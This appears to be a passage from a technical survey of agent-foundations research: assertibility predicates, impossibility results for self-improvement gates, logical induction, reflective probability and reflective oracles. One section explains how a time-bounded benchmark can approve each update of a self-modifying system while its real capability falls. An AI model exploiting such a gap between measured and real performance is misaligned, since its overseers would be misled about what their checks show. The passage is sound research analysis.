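Weaver's solution adds a predicate J to the theory, where J(A) means that A is assertible, or that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The axioms include A → J(A), but not J(A) → A. Weaver omits the second because accepting it would mean endorsing every justification, including any that relies on it.

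The logic is intuitionistic, so it doesn't assume that J(A) is either true or false. These restrictions prevent a paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬J(L). If L holds, then so do ¬J(L) and, by the first principle, J(L). This is a contradiction, so L is false. The argument stops there because the system lacks the principle J(L) → L, which would let us infer ¬J(L) from ¬L, and therefore L, making the system inconsistent.

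Weaver starts with a sound theory S containing PA, adds the axioms for J, and adds another axiom stating that all these axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves that each of its own theorems is assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rules of inference preserve assertibility. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the system can't infer that it is consistent.

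A machine could then act on J(A) as well as on A. It can infer J(A) if its assistant has proved A, or from A ∨ □A, and "A(n) for every n" becomes assertible if every instance is provable. Weaver proves that if A is a false sentence of arithmetic, the system never proves J(A), J(J(A)) or any longer iteration, so acting on such statements is safe when the system proves them.

A chain of agents is still difficult. If a successor may act on a proof of J(G), its parent learns J(J(G)), and the parent's own parent learns J(J(J(G))). Any fixed number of J's is safe, but a parent that doesn't know how many its successor will use has no obvious way to prove a statement with any particular number of them.

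Another way to avoid Gödel's theorem is to weaken arithmetic. Some systems that lack the axiom that every number has a successor can prove their own consistency. They can still prove versions of PA's Π₁ theorems, but without that axiom it is awkward to reason about programs that may run arbitrarily long.

### Gates that always give an answer

A system that improves itself needs a way to decide which changes to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what an automated gate can guarantee if it must always halt with a decision. A gate is sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves all of them.

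In their basic model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0. An update is an improvement if it raises the score. Let p be a program that outputs 0. For any gate, the recursion theorem gives a program q that runs the gate on the proposed update from p to q and does the opposite of what would justify the decision:

- If the gate approves q, then q outputs 0, so it is not an improvement.
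- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so it is.

Therefore, no gate is both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem on undecidable properties of programs, but their proof explicitly constructs the update that causes the problem.

They also consider a searcher that can read the code of a generator of proposals and only has to return some improvement whenever the generator offers one. This is impossible too, because the generator can propose one program that runs the searcher and outputs 0 if the searcher picks that program and 1 otherwise, and make all its other proposals copies of p.

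Randomness doesn't help a gate that always halts and errs with probability at most 1/3, because a deterministic gate could simulate it on every possible sequence of coin flips and give the more likely answer. Hiding the gate's code makes a bad proposal harder to find, but such a proposal still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

A gate can be sound without being complete by rejecting every update, or complete without being sound by approving every update. The Gödel machine's gate is sound if its proof system is, but it misses infinitely many improvements. This is because a program can list all the updates that have proofs, but no program can list all the real improvements, since that would include listing the programs that never output 1, which is impossible.

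Both guarantees hold again if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals. The searcher can then run every candidate, and a candidate that tries to run the searcher inside itself runs out of time. Moser and colleagues checked this result and the two impossibility theorems in Lean.

But the bounded score may rise while the real score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the current program solves them all, but too slowly for any to count toward the bounded score. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, the bounded score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate's verdict on the bounded score was correct every time. An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

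### Systems that improve without proofs

Current self-improving systems rarely prove that a change is good. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, survey systems that rewrite their own prompts, memory, weights or surrounding code. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a language-model agent modify its own code and uses benchmarks, not proofs, to evaluate the changes. Other systems estimate how well an agent's descendants will perform, or let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Zhang and colleagues construct abstract self-modifying programs and prove them equivalent to Gödel machines, but find no evidence that current language models have the full access to themselves that these programs require.

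Readers had already objected in 2013 that the proof-based model might be irrelevant. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one suggested that there could be ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on any one was unlikely to matter. On this view, one might as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. The reply was that a formal model gives researchers something definite to criticise. They can point out, for example, that separating the suggester from the verifier fails for agents that use probabilities, because new evidence can make a probable statement improbable but cannot invalidate a proof.

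One reason Yudkowsky started with proofs was that the risk of catastrophic failure accumulates over repeated self-modifications. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of such a failure, the probability of getting through 1,000 changes is only about 37%. Testing may leave a risk like this at every step, but proofs from true axioms don't. Yudkowsky accepted that the model was far from how a realistic AI would work, but thought that solving it would clear up a conceptual confusion, much as the idea of a full game tree does for chess. Fallenstein and Soares add that formal logic suits reasoning about source code, even if it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world.

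Learned systems may not face the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as recounted in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). He did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. The drift that Moser and colleagues describe is more directly relevant to current systems, since it requires only a benchmark with a time limit.

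## Probabilities for statements not yet proved

A FairBot with a proof budget defects whenever it fails to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, even if cooperation seemed likely. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about what the program will do before it has a proof. Probability is the obvious way to express that confidence, but the standard theory assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

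*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer that runs a known algorithm. Someone may be unsure of its output because they haven't seen the input, which might depend on a coin toss. They may also be unsure because they haven't worked out what the algorithm does. Perhaps it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. They could find the digit by reasoning alone, but not how the coin landed. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic already settles, such as the digit.

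Probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about an uncomputed digit of π. If A implies B, the theory requires that A be no more probable than B. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose B is true. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies B, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of B. Likewise, an agent that is certain of arithmetic and of an opponent's source code must give probability 0 or 1 to every statement about what the program outputs, provided the program halts.

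I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. It also affects a standard defence of the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti argued that someone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But as Ellery Eells observed, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can make a Dutch book, so only someone who knows all of logic is safe. Others, including Ian Hacking, proposed requiring B to be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This leaves open what probabilities an agent should use before it finds the proof, which is when it needs them.

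### Measures on complete theories

In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out what consistent probabilities for all the sentences of a formal language would look like. For PA, a function Pr from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Pr(φ) = 1 if PA proves φ.
- Pr(φ) = 0 if PA refutes φ.
- Pr(φ ∨ ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

Model theory gives another way to describe coherent probabilities. A theory is complete if it contains, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. Each complete and consistent theory that extends PA describes one way the numbers could be that is consistent with the axioms of PA. Some of these theories contain "PA is consistent" and others contain its negation. A coherent probability is a measure that spreads a total weight of 1 over the set of all these theories, and Pr(φ) is the weight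 of the theories that contain φ.

No program can compute such a function. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this by showing that a computable probability could be turned into a computable complete theory.

1. Suppose a program can calculate Pr(φ) to any desired precision, for every φ.
2. List all the sentences. The first sentence and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1, so at least one is positive. Calculate both more and more precisely until one is definitely above 0, and accept that one.
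3. Do the same for the next sentence and its negation, each combined with what has been accepted so far. At least one combination has positive probability, because the two probabilities add up to that of the accepted part.
4. Continue through the list. The accepted sentences never contradict PA or each other, because a contradiction has probability 0. They therefore form a complete and consistent theory extending PA.
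5. A program can list this theory, which contradicts Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

Asking only for a program that approximates Pr from below doesn't help. Since Pr(φ) = 1 − Pr(¬φ), a lower bound on Pr(¬φ) gives an upper bound on Pr(φ), so the program could calculate both bounds.

Limit-computable probabilities can be constructed by going through the sentences in order and accepting each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it. No program can decide in general whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none and revise its output if it finds one. Each sentence changes status only finitely often, so the output converges to a complete theory. Sentences in the theory get probability 1 and all others get 0. Averaging several such theories gives values in between.

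Mercier and colleagues consider this of little use to a finite reasoner, because the reasoner can never tell from the calculation how close the current value is to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates converge.

### Putnam's two requirements

Mercier and colleagues studied a project of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted an inductive logic, a formal theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. Putnam thought its language should be rich enough for empirical science and that its probabilities should be accessible, since such a logic would be a design for a learning machine. Science uses mathematics, so the language needs at least arithmetic.

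In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir added empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic and gave every arithmetical truth probability 1. No formula of arithmetic defines these probabilities. If one did, "x has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Suppose some formula True(x) held of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. The diagonal lemma would supply a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝), so L would be true if and only if it was not.

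Gaifman and Snir responded by requiring definability only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, which determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain hardly any arithmetic, even though arithmetic was the reason for enriching the language.

They trace the difficulty to a harmless-looking rule called the Gaifman condition. Under this condition, the probability of "some number has property F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has F. Together with the axioms of PA, the condition forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one to have probability 0. PA settles the simplest sentences correctly. Suppose the probabilities are also right for every sentence of the form F(n). If some number has F, one of these sentences has probability 1, and so does "some number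 has F". If no number has F, the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has F is 0 for every n, so the limit is also 0. Repeating the argument extends the result to sentences with any number of quantifiers.

The Gaifman condition follows if every object has a name in the language, as philosophers often assume when they picture evidence as a sequence of observed individuals. Without the Gaifman condition, Pr can assign positive probability to theories in which PA is inconsistent even though no particular number codes a contradiction. The probabilities can then be limit-computable, but they can't be computable, by the five-step argument.

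Limit-computable probabilities have a further defect. When all numbers pass some mechanical check, we might want a reasoner to approach certainty of this as it sees more and more of them pass. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no coherent, limit-computable method does this for every such statement. Repeating the five-step argument with an oracle for the halting problem shows why. If such a method existed, a program with this oracle could calculate the limiting probabilities to any precision, and so list a complete theory containing every true statement of this kind. This theory would be right about everything that programs with the oracle do, so Gödel's argument would apply to those programs as well.

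Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a related result in 2013. It assumes only a very weak form of coherence, but also that the probabilities are not dogmatic, which roughly means that they rule nothing out without a disproof. A computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit must therefore stay unsure forever about some true laws of arithmetic.

### A probability function that describes itself

An agent that reasons about its own beliefs needs a language with a symbol for them. In 2013 Christiano found that probabilities can avoid Tarski's theorem if they are very slightly imprecise. The result came from a week-long workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced it, they spent the week proving that one version after another would fail.

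Let P be a new symbol in the language, intended to stand for the probability function Pr. The reflection scheme says that for every sentence φ, including those that contain P, and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If φ has a probability strictly between a and b, the scheme assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Consider a sentence W equivalent to P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3, which amounts to "this sentence has a probability below 30%". If Pr(W) were below 0.3, the scheme would assign probability 1 to P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3, and therefore to W. If Pr(W) were above 0.3, W would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so Pr(W) is exactly 0.3. The scheme then assigns probability 1 to P(⌜W⌝) lying in any given open interval around 0.3, such as 0.2999 to 0.3001. But it assigns probability 0.3 to P(⌜W⌝) being slightly below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to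 its being 0.3 or slightly above.

The strict inequalities are essential. If the scheme also held for a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, we could set both a and b to 0.3. It would then be certain that P(⌜W⌝) is exactly 0.3, so W would be false and have probability 0.

The proof that such a function exists uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns assignments that give each point of a compact convex space a non-empty convex subset of that space. If such an assignment has a closed graph, a form of continuity, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

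1. The points are the coherent probability functions for the extended language, over some base theory T that does not mention P. A mixture of two coherent functions is coherent, so the space is convex. It is also compact, because coherence is a matter of equations between numbers from 0 to 1.
2. To each function p, assign the set of all coherent functions that give probability 1 to every statement a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b for which a < p(φ) < b.
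3. This set is convex, because a mixture of functions that give a statement probability 1 also gives it probability 1.
4. The set is not empty. Any finite number of these statements only require P to take values in certain intervals, and T leaves us free to interpret P that way. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, all the statements can hold together.
5. The graph is closed. If a sequence of functions approaches p, and a < p(φ) < b, then from some point on the functions in the sequence also give φ a probability strictly between a and b. The requirements for p therefore carry over to the limit.
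6. By Kakutani's theorem, some function belongs to its own set. This function satisfies the reflection scheme.

Christiano argued, in a talk abstract from MIRI's *Upcoming Talks at Harvard and MIT*, that the result significantly reduces the philosophical importance of Tarski's theorem. Its use for trusting a successor was less clear. The proof shows that a suitable function exists but not how to calculate it, and no program can calculate it if T contains PA. According to the announcement, nobody had yet worked through how an agent would use the function to approve a rewrite of itself. A reader also noticed that the axioms of T can't mention P, so induction, for example, isn't guaranteed for statements about probabilities. An agent would probably need such induction to reason about a long line of successors. A version of the procrastination paradox also remains.

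### Prices that nobody can exploit

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires only that no efficient method can exploit the mistakes in its probabilities, which need not be coherent at any finite time. It treats the probability of a statement φ as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A probability of 0.4 means that anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 40 cents.

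- A deductive process lists more theorems each day. On day n, for example, it might have listed everything that PA proves in at most n characters.
- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n.
- A trader has a strategy for each day, which specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down the strategy for day n in a time polynomial in n.
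- A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed so far true.

A trader's holdings have some value in each plausible world. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above, so the trader risks a finite amount and can gain without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

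Suppose the price of φ is 40 cents and the price of ¬φ is 50 cents. A trader who buys one share of each pays 90 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so the pair is worth $1. The trader makes 10 cents without knowing what φ means, and the profit is the same even if PA can neither prove nor refute φ.

To make this a continuous strategy, let s be the sum of the two prices, and let the trader buy 1 − s shares of each sentence, where a negative number means selling. With s = 0.9, the trader buys 0.1 shares of each for 9 cents in total, and together the shares are worth 10 cents. In general the profit is (1 − s)², which is never negative. If s stayed at 0.9, the trader would gain a cent a day forever and exploit the market. In a logical inductor the total of (1 − s)² over all days must therefore be finite, so s approaches 1 and can differ from it by 0.1 or more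 on only finitely many days.

### Finding the prices

Traders react to prices, and the prices must depend on those reactions. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this circularity with an algorithm that does the following on day n.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficiently computable ones. A program can produce this list by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit.
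2. For each trader and each budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, it makes a cautious version that scales down its trades so that it never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. It combines all the cautious versions into a single trading firm, in which the version of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. It finds prices at which the firm's trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

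The firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total, so it doesn't exploit the market. Its losses can't exceed the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2. If some efficiently computable trader exploited the market, a cautious version of that trader would too, and the rest of the firm could lose at most $2, so the firm would also exploit the market. Since the firm doesn't, no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

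The prices in step 4 exist by L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that it maps to itself. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The map raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, but keeps it between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the firm buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only those that already cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm uses fractions close to a fixed point, so it allows the firm a gain of 2⁻ⁿ.

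If the firm consisted only of the trader from the example, the map would move prices of 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.60. At the new prices the trader sells, so the map moves them back. The fixed points are the pairs that add up to 1, such as 0.45 and 0.55. Repeating the adjustment from these starting prices never reaches a fixed point, so the algorithm instead tries every possible price list until one works.

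Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map, so the traders' strategies have to be continuous. If discontinuous strategies were allowed, no logical inductor could exist. For example, a sentence can state that its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader with a discontinuous strategy could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, and would win at any price. A continuous strategy has to switch gradually from buying to selling, so there is a price at which it does neither.

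### What the prices learn

The price of every sentence converges. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense, so they define a probability measure on complete theories.

Garrabrant and colleagues care more about what happens before the limit. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general and the program takes longer and longer to run. Let φₙ be the statement that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. PA can prove each φₙ by tracing the run, though the proof may take far more than n days to appear. A trader could buy a share of φₙ when it costs less than 99 cents, then wait for the proof before buying again. This trader never has more than $1 at risk and makes at least a cent each time. So the price of φₙ on day n must approach $1, however long the proofs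 take.

The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can generate efficiently. Suppose an agent meets a series of opponents whose code is easy to generate and who each provably cooperate. Then, for all large enough n, the market predicts by day n that the nth opponent will cooperate, even if the proof is far too long for a bounded FairBot to find.

When there is no pattern to find, the prices match the frequencies. If no efficient strategy can tell which distant digits of π are 7s, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents before the digit is known. This connects logical induction to algorithmic randomness, a field that defines a random sequence as one on which no betting strategy of a certain kind can win unlimited money.

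The universal semimeasure, inspired by Ray Solomonoff's work, is an uncomputable predictor that favours sequences with short programs. A logical inductor's limiting prices can also be used to predict sequences, and they give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it. The reverse is not true, because the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of complete theories extending PA, which the semimeasure can't do.

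If PA doesn't refute φ, the limiting price of φ is above 0. A trader can spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls to 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls to 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1, and φ would remain true in some plausible world.

It follows that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market by day n gives a probability close to 1 to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. Bounded programs such as DupocBot sometimes need a proof of a statement like this, and it may be too long for them to find. But the probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays strictly between 0 and 1 forever, as we would expect from the result about true universal statements.

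### Trust in later beliefs

PA can describe the market's algorithm, so there are sentences about the market's own prices. For each day n, one such sentence is true if and only if its price that day is below 80 cents. As n grows, that price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. As with W, a tiny imprecision removes the contradiction.

The prices also reflect trust in later prices. Today's price of a sentence is approximately today's expectation of its price on any given later day. Now take today's probability of φ on the condition that its probability later will be above 95%. This comes to at least about 95%, even if φ seems unlikely today. In general,

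Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) is at least approximately p.

The exact theorem replaces the condition "> p" with a gradual threshold, because with a sharp one it would fail for paradoxical sentences. Suppose φ states that its own later probability will be below 50%. If that probability is 50% or more, φ is false, and today's prices reflect this implication.

Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for PA's own proofs, but the market has a probabilistic version of it, even for sentences it currently considers unlikely. Critch (2016), in *Logic and Computation Seminar*, presented this self-trust as one of the algorithm's main features, along with its ability to assign high probabilities to theorems long before anyone could find the proofs. However, the self-trust theorem covers only later prices of the same algorithm. It doesn't show that a successor with different code will act well, and it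 holds only as n goes to infinity, so it guarantees nothing about a particular rewrite on a particular day.

### The cost of waiting

The logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor. The theorems show that errors eventually become small, but not when.

No program can calculate, for every sentence, how long the price takes to come within a given distance of its limit. Such a program could be used to calculate the limiting prices, which are a coherent probability for PA, and the five-step argument that Mercier and colleagues use shows that no program can calculate such a probability.

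The algorithm is also extremely slow. To check one candidate price list for k sentences, it may have to consider 2ᵏ combinations of truth values, or about 10³⁰ for 100 sentences. It may also have to check a huge number of lists. Allowing only traders that run quickly, for example in time proportional to n², would make the algorithm faster but less capable. The algorithm also doesn't select which sentences to work on, so an agent can't direct it to the few that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run but which resembles practical methods that combine the advice of many experts.

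Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that in some sense learns logic, without knowing every theorem from the start. Logical induction seems to be at least a partial answer. Each day's prices are computable and therefore never coherent, but the errors shrink over time.

### Choosing actions with these beliefs

An agent can use the probability of "the opponent cooperates" as a prediction, but it also has to estimate what would happen after each of its own actions. The obvious method is to calculate the expected payoff conditional on taking each action. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed that this can go wrong even if the agent's beliefs satisfy the reflection scheme.

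Let G be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1, so that G has probability 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Action B always pays $5. Since G is false with probability 0.9, A looks worth $9. But if the agent is certain that it will take B, then A has probability 0, and P(⌜A⌝) may be a positive infinitesimal. The reflection scheme fixes P only up to infinitesimal differences, so it does not restrict the ratio of P(⌜G ∧ A⌝) to P(⌜A⌝), which is the conditional probability of G given A. If this ratio is 0.6, A looks worth only $4, so the agent takes B, as it was certain it would.

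One contributor to the discussion suggested dropping the condition, so that the agent calculates only the expected value of the payoff formula for A. This gives $9, but in games it leads to the standard equilibria of game theory, including defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The chicken rule has a different drawback, because an agent that takes A whenever A has probability 0 can imagine taking A only in a world where its own probability function gives probability 0 to A, and therefore to that world.

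Logical inductors have a similar weakness. If the market underestimates A's payoff, a trader can bet on that payoff conditional on the agent taking A. But if the agent never takes A, the bet is always called off, and nobody profits from correcting the mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices conditional on a sentence ψ form a logical inductor for PA plus ψ. This result doesn't help if ψ states that the agent takes an action that PA proves it won't take. PA plus ψ is then inconsistent, and once the deductive process reveals this, no plausible worlds remain in which a trader could profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how well their method handles impossible premises, so it doesn't settle the problem of logical counterfactuals.

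A common remedy in machine learning is exploration, or occasionally taking an action that doesn't look best. If the agent explores on day n with probability 1/n, independently each day, it will almost certainly explore infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. Traders then keep getting chances to profit from a bad estimate. The average daily loss from exploring still goes to zero, provided that the loss on any one day is bounded. If the probability were 1/n² instead, the agent would almost certainly stop exploring after finitely many days.

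But exploration shows an agent what happens when it departs from its usual behaviour, which may differ from what would happen if it changed that behaviour. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day, and the predictor can foresee its usual choice but not when it will explore. If the agent usually takes both boxes, it gets $1,000, and on the rare days when it takes only the opaque box, it gets nothing. If it usually takes only the opaque box, it gets $1,000,000, and on the rare days when it takes both, it gets $1,001,000. In either case it gets $1,000 more on the days when it takes both boxes, so it learns to take both and ends up with $1,000 a day instead of $1,000,000.

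Exploration also assumes that the agent can recover from a bad choice. An agent can't safely try a rewrite even once to learn whether it would destroy the agent's ability to correct mistakes.

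## Agents that predict agents as powerful as themselves

An agent that learns from experience may meet another agent that is learning about it at the same time. Each then has to predict how the other will behave, which depends on its own behaviour. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

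*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two deterministic programs that play matching pennies with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's source code. The first program wins if the moves match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first plays heads and the second predicts this, the second plays tails. But if the first predicts that, it plays tails too. The programs can't both predict correctly, because for any pair of moves, the loser would have played differently had it predicted the other's move. Two FairBots don't have this problem, because each does what it expects the other to do.

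An oracle for the halting problem lets a program predict any ordinary program, but not every program that uses the same oracle.

### The grain of truth problem

Classical game theory avoids the difficulty by letting players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. But the definition doesn't explain why players who don't know each other's strategies would play an equilibrium.

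In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer offered an explanation of how players can approach equilibrium in games that repeat forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponents might use, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to its beliefs. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies its opponents actually use, then play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

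It is hard to ensure that a player's set of hypotheses includes its opponent's actual strategy, because an opponent that reasons about the player tends to fall outside that set. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of a class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that contains best responses to beliefs about its own members. For each time t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until time t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. A player who believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies does best by cooperating until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defecting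 forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside the class.

A class that contains only one Nash equilibrium also meets the condition, but its players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too big because it is uncountable, so no player can give every strategy in it positive probability.

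### AIXI and the environments it leaves out

The same problem affects AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal learning agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits by combining the predictions of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. AIXI extends this to an agent that acts. It weights all computable environments in the same way and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

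AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments. AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not among them. Restricting AIXI to a computable predictor would not solve this. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs the predictor and outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability. The program's output is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

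*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Giving AIXI a deterministic oracle doesn't make it part of its own world. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that if the hypotheses may use such an oracle, the best predictor for them is again too hard to compute with that oracle.

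### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced an oracle that answers some questions at random. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may flip coins, and it may call the same oracle. For programs that always halt and output 0 or 1, an oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

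- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. Each call is independent of the others.

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

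1. If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then q would be 1, and 1 − q would be 0.
2. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then q would be 0, and 1 − q would be 1.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so q is 1/2.

The oracle must therefore answer this question at random, giving each answer with probability 0.5. If the program queries the oracle about 0.3 instead, then by the same argument the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, which matches the probability of the sentence W in Christiano's reflection scheme.

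A program can't make the oracle wrong by querying it repeatedly. Suppose a program queries the oracle twice about whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − q)². This must equal 1/2, so q is about 0.29.

If a program may run forever, the oracle also has to divide the probability that it never halts between the outputs 0 and 1. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can treat the probability of 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.8.

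### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

1. A candidate consists of two tables. One lists the probability that each program outputs 1, and the other lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question.
2. Given a candidate, make a new table of answers. The probability of yes is 1 if M's listed probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, it can be anything from 0 to 1.
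3. Make a new table of programs by following each program for one step. If it halts with output 1 or 0, write 1 or 0. If it flips a coin, average the listed probabilities of the two programs it may turn into. If it calls the oracle, do the same with the listed probability of a yes.
4. The new tables allowed by these rules form a non-empty convex set, and the assignment has a closed graph. By the theorem, some candidate is among its own new tables.
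5. This candidate's answers are correct for programs that call an oracle giving those very answers, so it describes a reflective oracle.

The proof shows why the oracle needs randomness. If it had to answer yes or no for certain when the probability is exactly p, the only values allowed in step 2 would be 0 and 1. The set {0, 1} is not convex, so the theorem would not apply. The program that does the opposite shows that the conclusion would also be false.

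### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. It can't just simulate the world many times for each action, because the world may contain other agents that simulate it in return. Instead, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (utility of action 1 − utility of action 0).

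The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, takes action 1 if the answer is yes, and otherwise takes action 0. This always gives an action with the highest expected utility. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose both players in matching pennies choose this way. If the second player chose heads with probability above 1/2, the first would always play heads. The second would then always play tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the second player chooses heads with probability exactly 1/2. A similar argument applies to the first player. The randomness in their moves comes from the oracle, since neither program flips a coin to choose its move.

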